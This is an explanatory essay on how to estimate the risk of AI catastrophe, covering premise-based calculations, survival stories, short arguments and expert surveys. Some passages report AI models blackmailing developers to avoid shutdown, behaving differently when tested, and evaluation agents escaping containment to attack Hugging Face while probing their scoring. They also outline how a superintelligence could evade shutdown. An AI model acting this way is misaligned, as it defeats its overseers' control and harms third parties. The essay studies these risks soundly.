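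Readers who find Soares's example of microscopic machines frighteningly plausible may become more confident of catastrophe than the evidence justifies. Others may find it ridiculous and dismiss the whole risk, although Soares offers it as one example among several. The sensible response to a doubtful detail is to discount only the part of the risk that depends on it.

Carlsmith had a similar worry about his own argument. It seemed to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong. He also noted that he mostly discussed AI risk with friends and colleagues, who were far more concerned about it than most people. He tried to allow for both doubts in his percentages but found it difficult.

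We should expect people who have just read a vivid story about an AI takeover to overestimate its probability. Writing down a probability for each step offers some protection, because multiplying them shows how much the details reduce the probability of the whole story. But this method is open to Yudkowsky's objection, and we should expect people who have just filled in a long list of percentages to give estimates that are too low.

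### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) classifies the ways humanity could survive. It begins with a two-step argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful systems will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step is false, and the paper describes two ways for each to fail.

| Way to survive | What happens | Main difficulty |
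|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI has improved quickly, and millions of systems with human-level abilities might be dangerous enough |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Everyone has to stop, although each country or company gains by continuing |
| Alignment | Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | People and AI systems may compete for resources, and people will try to control the systems |
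| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | People and off-switches sometimes fail, but oversight must work almost perfectly for thousands of years |

AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones above it have failed, the risk is 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the risk is 66%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is only 1 in 10,000. Someone who has most faith in alignment might give the four ways a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of success, which leaves a risk of 21.6%. A pessimist who puts every chance of success somewhere between 5% and 25% should get a risk between 32% and 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues give 24% for the lower end, which would be right for five ways to survive.)

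The mathematics is the same as in the six-premise argument, because a catastrophe again requires several things to go wrong. But in this version, a person who rejects a story about disaster as speculation must say how they expect humanity to survive, and that story may be equally speculative. For example, if you think there is an 80% chance that a technical barrier or a ban will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, the total risk is below 5% only if you are also more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will succeed when those fail.

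Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because they think each way of surviving faces serious difficulties. That doesn't follow from the difficulties alone, since one dependable way is enough. If oversight had a 99% chance of working after everything else had failed, the risk could be no more than 1%. Yudkowsky's complaint also applies here, because an optimist could list ten ways to survive, give each an even chance, and arrive at a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

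### Whether the ways fail together

The argument doesn't require the four ways of surviving to be independent, since each probability is conditional on the earlier ways failing. But it is easy to forget this when choosing the numbers. In the earlier example, where alignment is either hard or easy, suppose that each way has a 90% chance of failing if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each then has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all four fail is 33%, not the 6.25% it would be if they were independent.

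Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to expect such a connection. If AI systems compete with people for resources, their goals are less likely to be compatible with ours, and people will find it harder to detect and disable them. Alignment and oversight also both rely on fallible people.

In other cases, the failure of one safeguard could help another succeed. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. If the measure had failed in 2030, the disaster might have led to a ban. In *AI Survival Stories*, they suggest preparing to use any accidents that happen as grounds for a ban. They later told critics that they do not support causing accidents.

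The time frame Cappelen and colleagues use also raises the risk, because they consider the next few thousand years, not just the years up to 2070. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 years. They discuss the reply that AI could help to make AI safer, but they expect new abilities to outpace safety measures from time to time. As in Thorstad's calculations about future centuries, the result depends heavily on whether the risk eventually falls close to zero. The 6.25% therefore does not confirm Carlsmith's 5%, which covers a much shorter period.

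In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) proposes combining the two methods. A list of premises gives a lower bound on the risk, because a catastrophe could happen in some other way. A list of ways to survive gives an upper bound, because something not on the list could save humanity. For example, he suggests that there could be many superhuman AI systems, and the aligned ones could keep the others in check.

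Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, since their list may leave out ways to survive, and they are happy to add that possibility as a fifth way. If the first four each had an even chance of failing, a fifth with an even chance would cut the risk from 6.25% to about 3%. But they doubt that their list leaves out much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better party. The friend could have some other reason, but probably won't.

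The comparison makes the problem sound easier than it is, because people have been to many parties but have never lived alongside extremely powerful AI. Dung's bounds hold only if the individual probabilities are right. If a forecaster overestimates the probability of every premise, the product can be far above the true risk, even though it leaves out other routes to catastrophe.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

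All these calculations use a single probability for each step, but hardly anyone is certain what those probabilities should be. Another approach is to give each step a range of probabilities and calculate the range of results. Carlsmith tried a rough version of this and got a range somewhat narrower than 1% to 40%, but he warned that the method missed some of the connections between the steps.

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and the probability of each is either 30% or 90%. You don't know which, so you consider the two equally likely and treat the steps as independent. There are 64 possible combinations:

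| Steps with a 90% probability | Number of combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.07% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 2% |
| 4 | 15 | 6% |
| 5 | 6 | 18% |
| 6 | 1 | 53% |

The average risk is 4.7%, the same as you would get by giving every step its average probability of 60%. But the risk is 2% or less in 42 of the 64 combinations, about two thirds. A few unlikely steps are enough to make the risk low, so it is high only when nearly every step is likely. Someone could therefore estimate the risk at about 5% and still think that learning more would probably lower their estimate.

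The average is still the right number for an expected value calculation. If a programme would remove a fiftieth of the risk in every combination, its expected benefit is a fiftieth of 4.7%, not of the more typical 2%. More than half of the total risk comes from the seven worst combinations, which a planner who used the typical figure would mostly ignore. Ranges are more useful for deciding what to find out. In the earlier example of the alignment worker, evidence that the risk is 0.07% would make malaria nets the better choice, while evidence that it is 53% would make alignment far better.

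The low results also depend on treating the steps as independent. If there is an even chance that all six probabilities are 30% or that all six are 90%, the average risk is 27%. Using ranges for the probabilities also doesn't account for the possibility that the list of steps is wrong. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that AI could cause a catastrophe by some simpler route, and that the risk in that case is 30%. If they otherwise accept the 4.7%, their overall estimate should be 7.2%.

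### How much the number of steps matters

The same argument for AI risk can be divided into almost any number of steps. Bales and colleagues present it as four questions: why AI systems would seek power, why they would get it, why that would be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy such systems. Carlsmith uses either six premises or three, and Cappelen and colleagues begin with two. Dividing a step into smaller ones doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, as long as the probabilities of the smaller steps multiply to the probability of the original step.

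A step lowers the estimate only if a catastrophe requires it and it is still uncertain after all the earlier steps have happened. In the earlier comparison, malaria nets overtake alignment work if the baseline risk is 0.5% instead of 5%. A critic could lower the risk that far by adding ten more such steps, each with a probability of 80%, or a single step with a probability of about 10%. Good evidence that people would nearly always shut down a dangerous system in time would therefore lower the estimate as much as all ten steps.

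## Arguments for AI risk with few steps

Some advocates think the case for AI risk needs only about four claims, which most people can assess without specialist knowledge. If they're right, critics can't dismiss the conclusion as the product of a long series of guesses. But the most doubtful step in a short argument can be hard to notice when it is part of a broader claim.

### Three short versions

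Linchuan Zhang, who blogs as Linch, tried to write the simplest version he could. Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, makes these claims:

1. The largest technology companies are building systems that will outdo people at nearly every task of economic or military importance.
2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the world, not just answer questions.
3. Developers can't specify what the systems will want or verify what they will do.
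4. This can end very badly.

*Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe* (2026) criticises earlier introductions for being full of insider jargon, sounding like science fiction, or repeatedly stopping to explain how they differed from other arguments.

*The Basic Case For Doom*, another blog post, also has four steps: people will build superintelligent AI, it will pursue long-term goals, they will fail to align it, and it will then kill everyone or do something about as bad. The post asks readers whether any of these is obviously false, and points out that giving each a 50% chance makes the risk 1 in 16, or about 6%. The post's own estimates of 50%, 60%, 30% and 70% also multiply to about 6%.

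The author puts the chance of building superintelligence in the next decade at 50%, but the conclusion is about the next few decades. If the chance over that longer period were 90%, multiplying it by the author's other three figures would give a risk of 11%. One commenter puts the chance for the next decade below 10%, which would give a risk of at most 1.3% with the same three figures.

The shortest argument is Reardon's, in *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk*. Reardon argues that human intelligence produced nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and AI will provide far more intelligence, so we should expect more such dangers, and sooner. Reardon allows that AI might help defenders more than attackers, but thinks nobody can be confident of this. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, also argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would provide, whether or not a system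 escapes control. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed the whole risk because they find rogue AI implausible.

| Argument | What goes wrong | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Linch | Very capable systems pursue goals that differ from ours | How likely each step is |
| *The Basic Case For Doom* | A superintelligent system with unintended goals kills everyone | Why people wouldn't stop the system while it was still weak |
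| Reardon | More intelligence leads to more dangerous technology | How likely a catastrophe is, and whether alignment would prevent it |

### Whether AI will surpass people

In February 2026, Linch judged that AI systems were better than the best humans at a few things, such as chess and weather forecasting. He thought they were about as good as skilled professionals at many others, including coding and competition mathematics, and slightly worse than people at most tasks. The heads of the leading AI companies say they intend to build systems that match or surpass people in general, and their companies are spending enormous sums to do so.

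Linch also argues that AI has usually progressed faster than forecasters expected. In 1997, experts expected a program that could beat the best Go players to take a century, but it took about 20 years. In a 2022 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to write simple Python functions by 2027, although a commercial coding assistant released in 2021 could already write some. Linch guessed that AI was writing 70–95% of new Python code in the United States by early 2026.

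Forecasters have also greatly overestimated the speed of AI progress. The organisers of a 1956 conference hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards human-level AI in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses this example to show that researchers often mistake the next step towards human-level AI for the last one. It compares each solved benchmark to a false summit, from which climbers can see that the mountain continues.

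Current forecasts differ by decades. According to Linch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks generally superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects it in five to ten years. Both run companies trying to build it. Bales and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave it an even chance of arriving by 2047, and report that in January 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected human-level AI in 2032. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was still October 2032, so two and a half years of rapid progress had barely changed it.

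Linch says the timing could be 3 years or 30, but that this uncertainty doesn't weaken his basic argument. That is true if the question is only whether a catastrophe could happen, but the timing matters to someone choosing a career now, because 30 years would give other people much more time to solve the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will probably keep improving indefinitely but deny that this will leave people helpless. Modern humans have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better tools have made them far more powerful. So they think we should compare AI systems with people who have AI of their own. A person can add little to a chess program, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important real-world tasks to be like chess, because in most areas either speed matters less or chance limits how well anyone can do.

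*AI as Normal Technology* makes two testable predictions: that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* argues that both are failing or soon will. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

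That seriously weakens the prediction but doesn't quite refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity voluntarily. Persuading an engineer to disable a safety system would be a better test. Still, their claim that people can keep control draws support from the prediction, and the evidence so far counts against the prediction.

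In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project, which forecasts fast and dangerous AI progress, disputes the idea that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. The group compares intelligence to size. We can't say exactly what makes one object larger than another, since a long thin snake is larger than a person in one way and smaller in another, but a jumbo jet is larger than both. If AI becomes capable enough, fine distinctions between kinds of intelligence may matter just as little.

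The two sides also disagree about how quickly people will adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that hospitals and courts mostly use decades-old statistical methods for important decisions, partly for safety. One newer tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project replies that doctors started using AI without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. It expects adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and sees little to stop the companies from using their own systems immediately.

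The slow adoption of AI is a better argument about jobs than about catastrophe. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson discusses whether AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that he agrees with them about the economy, where growth has been average and US unemployment is below 5%, but not about the dangers. They concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for companies to reorganise their work. The same would be true of a misaligned system inside one AI company.

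### Whether AI will pursue goals

A system that only answers questions leaves people to decide what to do with the answers. Linch expects companies to build more independent systems because they will be worth more. A factory owner would pay more for a system that could run the factory than for one that only gave good advice on running it. Armies have a similar reason to prefer drones that plan their own attacks.

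Companies already sell systems that work through long tasks by themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a sixtyfold increase in under two and a half years, although METR later corrected its method and lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

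These figures show that AI systems can keep working towards a goal for longer than before. But a system that fails at 16-hour tasks half the time is too unreliable to be trusted with a factory. The figures also don't show that a system has any aim beyond its task. A commenter on *The Basic Case For Doom* asks whether the goals are the system's own or the ones people give it, since companies have a strong incentive to build systems that follow instructions.

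According to Bales and colleagues, the researcher Eric Drexler argues that developers could and should build very capable AI without goals of this kind. Carlsmith doubts that they will, because systems that pursue goals are so useful. He also thinks training could produce goals that nobody planned, because having goals helps a system do complex tasks.

A long-term goal would be dangerous mainly because money, computing power and survival help with many goals. Philosophers have questioned parts of this argument. Bales and colleagues describe Salib's objection that a system might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure its successor would keep its goals. Gallow examined several such aims and found the argument plausible for some but not for others. Goertzel adds that future systems will not have goals picked at random from all possible goals, because developers will influence them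 through their choice of data and training.

Goertzel's point weakens the claim in *The Basic Case For Doom* that only a tiny portion of possible goals would leave humans alive. If developers try to give a system one of those goals, how reliably they can do so matters more than how many other goals it could end up with. A commenter suggests giving a system the goal of using resources sparingly, which would counteract any tendency to acquire more. That would help if developers could reliably give systems the goals they choose, but Linch denies that they can.

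### Whether developers can check what they have built

Developers can usually correct bad behaviour they see. If a system insults customers, for example, it embarrasses the company, which then trains it to stop. Linch thinks this works up to a point, but less well when a system behaves differently in testing because it recognises the test, or when it faces a situation unlike any in its training.

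Bales and colleagues give the example of a system that researchers trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters. It learned to collect shields for protection, and it kept wasting time on them after the researchers moved it to a place with no monsters. Its behaviour during training hadn't shown whether it was collecting shields for safety or would collect them anywhere. Linch notes that in other laboratory tests, leading models were willing to blackmail developers to avoid being shut down.

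In July 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) caused harm outside the laboratory, which matters because critics could dismiss laboratory tests as artificial. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' computer security skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

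*OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) discusses two technical reports that OpenAI later published. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

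If METR is right, the agents attacked for a reason similar to the one that made the boat circle for points. They weren't trying to take over the world, but their developer had not intended the attack and failed to prevent it. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and says the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were.

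The incident is a problem for one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main arguments. They say an organisation won't trust a system with important decisions until it has behaved well in less important settings. If a robot asked to fetch paperclips quickly tries to steal them, its owner will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. This argument assumes that the early trials are harmless, but in July a test meant to measure dangerous abilities became an attack on another company.

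But the incident also supports their view that much of the protection will come from defences outside the AI system. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and analysed it largely with its own AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack to the failures people should expect from complex systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists it as documented evidence of a pattern that could lead to loss of control. Both can be right, since an accident with ordinary causes can still show that a safeguard doesn't work.

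Many people who argue about alignment treat it as either completely solved or not solved at all. A commenter on *The Basic Case For Doom* objects that no one treats car safety this way. Engineers make cars a little safer every year, and AI systems must already be partly aligned or nobody could use them. This is a good reason to doubt that a slight flaw in a system's goals must lead to disaster. It is less reassuring about a system that behaves well because it recognises a test, since the test would not show engineers the fault they need to fix.

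### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

We can measure what AI systems do and investigate incidents of misbehaviour. But nobody has observed misbehaviour leading to an irreversible catastrophe, so the evidence for that step has to be indirect. The lack of past catastrophes does not show that we are safe, because earlier systems were too weak to cause one.

Linch describes two ways an AI system could kill people. It might attack them to stop them from interfering or building a rival system. Or people might die as a side effect if, for example, it cooled the whole planet to run its data centres more efficiently. *The Basic Case For Doom* adds that the best human players can no longer beat the best chess programs, and that a much more intelligent system could probably find a way to beat us. But chess players start with equal forces, whereas an AI system would start with whatever access people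 had given it or it could steal, and people would control the buildings and the power supply.

In Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, seven philosophers and other researchers examine the objection that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous system. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply energy and chips, so it would have a reason to keep us alive until machines could run the whole economy. In 2016, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI system trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. (He has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it.)

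Swoboda and colleagues think it would probably be too late to do any of this once a superintelligence existed. It could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, and break into military networks. It could copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down, or make itself so important to power grids that switching it off would cause a disaster.

These replies assume a very high level of ability. Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. Linch also expects AI to become far more capable than people, but in his first claim he says only that it will be better at nearly every important task. A system could meet that description by being slightly better at each task, and a slightly better hacker may still get caught, as the agents did in July. A reader who accepts only Linch's first claim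 therefore can't assume the abilities that Swoboda and colleagues describe. Those abilities make the last step more plausible, but we are less likely to build a system that has them than one that is only slightly better than people.

Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about stopping dangerous systems before anyone builds them. But people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop, and competing companies have reasons to play it down. When campaigners asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined. In September 2026, Kahn reported that Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its training. This is far from an industry-wide agreement, but it shows that a company will sometimes slow down voluntarily.

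In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in which participants had to respond to a loss of control at an AI company. It concluded that monitoring and response fell well behind what current and near-future systems could do. Exercises like these can reveal gaps in preparation, but we can't use them to estimate how often a real emergency would end in permanent disaster, because the organisers decide what the imaginary AI system can do.

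### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor describe another way the future might go. As AI takes over more tasks, more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, as many factory workers now supervise machines. Without having to approve every action, people could audit systems before using them, monitor them for unusual behaviour, limit what each one can access, and set up automatic cut-offs. Companies would mostly want these controls anyway, because AI that makes too many mistakes is bad for business.

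They cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, which was known for its caution, became the leader, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise prepared to close after losing its licence. They admit that social media went differently, because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission because Linch and AI Futures Project both expect military competition to be one of the strongest reasons for giving AI more independence.

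They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements effectively ruled that out. They say the risk of nuclear war is different because no amount of observation now would tell us whether one will happen.

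The distinction is useful, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk. When 2% was the best estimate of the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit Earth, it was also the right number for deciding how much to spend on telescopes. If research could show whether catastrophic misalignment is possible, that is a reason to fund that research. Until then, the possibility that the true risk is zero should lower the estimate of the baseline risk, like any other doubt.

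Narayanan and Kapoor would also spend the money differently, on helping hospitals, schools and power companies find weaknesses in their computers and on improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In their 2026 essay, they estimate that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the most advanced systems, so restricting access can't protect people for long. They point out that software has been better than people at finding certain security flaws for years, and that it became an important tool for defenders. They concede that defenders did badly for a time after the internet arrived, when teenagers could shut down major websites.

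That essay is mostly about people misusing AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI as Normal Technology* that the same defences would help against misaligned systems. If they are right, alignment research has to compete with securing hospital networks as well as with distributing malaria nets. They credit alignment research with making language models less harmful and easier to sell, and say safety researchers have produced many good ideas for preventing accidents. But they doubt that alignment research will prevent misuse, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer's request from a thief's.

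*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* denies telling people that there is nothing to worry about. It expects powerful technologies to affect society in unpredictable ways, and it treats inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power as much more important than an AI takeover.

### Objections about attention and human error

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as misinformation and discrimination. They argue that such talk also benefits technology companies by making their products sound powerful and directing regulators towards problems that don't exist yet.

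Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of this. Interest in the ethics of current AI has held steady or grown, and organisations that study it have kept their funding. In 2024, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They allow that there could be some trade-offs. Cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, might do a lot about discrimination and almost nothing about extinction. (One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause.)

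If the objection were correct, alignment work would do less good overall because it would lead people to neglect present harms, but a catastrophe would be no less likely. Someone comparing causes should subtract the harm caused by this neglect, though the available evidence suggests that it is small.

Other critics argue that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or easily fooled, so we should correct those faults rather than spend much on imagined takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study takeovers to learn which human faults matter most. Also, if every bad decision counts as human weakness, then so does the cause of every technological disaster, and the advice to correct human weakness is almost no help in deciding what to do. The July incident did involve a human mistake, since people had set up an evaluation that failed to contain the agents,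 but they needed to understand the agents to see what was wrong with it.

### What a short argument has to establish

Linch's last claim covers much of what Carlsmith divides into separate premises, including whether a dangerous system could overpower people and whether they could recover. Merging them makes the argument easier to follow but doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. It may also make the argument harder to assess fairly, because a reader who agrees that AI "can" end badly has agreed only that a catastrophe is possible.

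The test in *The Basic Case For Doom* has a similar weakness, because a claim can have a 20% chance of being true without seeming ridiculous. If four claims each have that chance given the ones before, the risk is only 1 in 625. The table shows how probable each of four claims must be, given the ones before, for the catastrophe to reach a certain probability, assuming all four are equally probable.

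| Probability of catastrophe | Probability needed for each claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 84% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 0.5% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 18% |

Someone who says that catastrophe is likely has to argue that all four claims are very probable. The case for prioritising alignment requires a much lower probability of catastrophe. Nanda's argument requires a risk of 1%, and in the earlier comparison, which counted only people alive today, alignment work did about as well as malaria nets if the risk was 0.5%. A person could think each of the four claims is more likely false than true and still reach either figure.

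The claims don't have to be equally probable. Suppose a reader gives a 90% chance that AI will surpass people at most important tasks, an 80% chance that it will then pursue long-term goals, and a 50% chance that developers will fail to align it. The chance of all three is 36%, so this reader must think a catastrophe of this kind is unlikely, even if misaligned AI would certainly cause one. For the total risk to be 5%, misaligned AI would need about a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe, and for it to be 0.5%, only about 1.4%.

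The reader's decision could therefore depend on whether the probability of the last step is closer to 1% or 14%. Someone could reasonably choose either number, and the July attack is little help in deciding between them. It shows that agents can escape a test and that a well-defended company can detect them, but not how a much more capable system would fare.

The case for prioritising alignment also depends on the claims about goals, which Reardon's argument doesn't need. If the main danger is that people will use obedient AI to make weapons, making AI more obedient might not reduce the danger and could increase it. Someone convinced only by Reardon's argument has a strong reason to fund DNA screening and computer security. To prefer alignment research, they would also need to think that unintended goals account for a substantial part of the risk.

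## Estimates of the risk and how far to trust them

A reader unsure whether to give the last step of the argument 1% or 14% will find that AI experts disagree even more widely. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Surveys and forecasting tournaments give a narrower range, but one still wide enough to change whether alignment or malaria nets come out ahead.

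### Asking AI researchers

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the respondents' estimates of the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent answered one of three versions of the question.

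| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet the median was twice as high among people who answered the second version. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, as in the conjunction fallacy described earlier.

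Wording affected other answers even more. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but it didn't give a 50% chance that they could take over every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was put. Their estimates were much lower if they first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown that they are unaffected.

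Using the mean answer instead of the median also makes the baseline risk three times as high, because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean in an expected value calculation.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the first question had doubled to 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Since people tend to answer in round numbers, a small change of opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

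About 10% of those invited to the newer survey replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the earlier survey framed its questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like these may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Many respondents may also know little about the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* concludes that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates, but this could be because worried people think about it more.

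Less careful samples have worse problems than these. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose median answer to a similar question, before the event began, was between 40% and 60%, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, covers filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. The organisers admitted that the sample was unrepresentative, because they had used their own contacts and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

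A large group can agree without adding much evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey that put AI Impacts' question to 241 AI models. The models learned from human writing, including articles about these surveys, so their answer probably repeats what people have already said.

### Ten per cent of what, and by when

Individual estimates are even harder to compare, because people have different periods and conditions in mind. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI above 10% within the next decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without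 a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Hubinger's 10% covers a single decade, so it is a much bolder claim than the 10% in the AI Impacts survey, which had no deadline. If the risk stayed at 10% a decade, the cumulative risk would reach about 54% by 2100. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that such a probability is uninformative without its time span and assumptions. It also distinguishes extinction from the collapse of civilisation, which some people could survive.

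The AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. The two may be almost equally bad for a longtermist, but the calculations for people alive today assume that everyone dies. If half of the respondents' 10% is for futures in which people survive but are disempowered, those calculations should use a figure closer to 5%.

### Superforecasters and experts

AI researchers have no special training in predicting the future, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compared experts with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters.

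Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.1%, and AI experts put it at 12%. Ezra Karger of the institute defines such a catastrophe, in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts' estimates were about eight times as high for extinction and six times as high for catastrophe.

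In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced the first evidence about who was more accurate, based on questions that had since resolved. In one of the results, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, and experts had given 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, superforecasters more so.

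This is a reason to trust superforecasters less on AI, but the comparison includes only advances that happened. A forecaster who had given 90% to every prediction about AI, however implausible, would have beaten both groups. A forecaster could also be wrong about how quickly AI will improve but right that people will survive it.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of 339 experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even knowing which expert to believe would leave a good deal of doubt.

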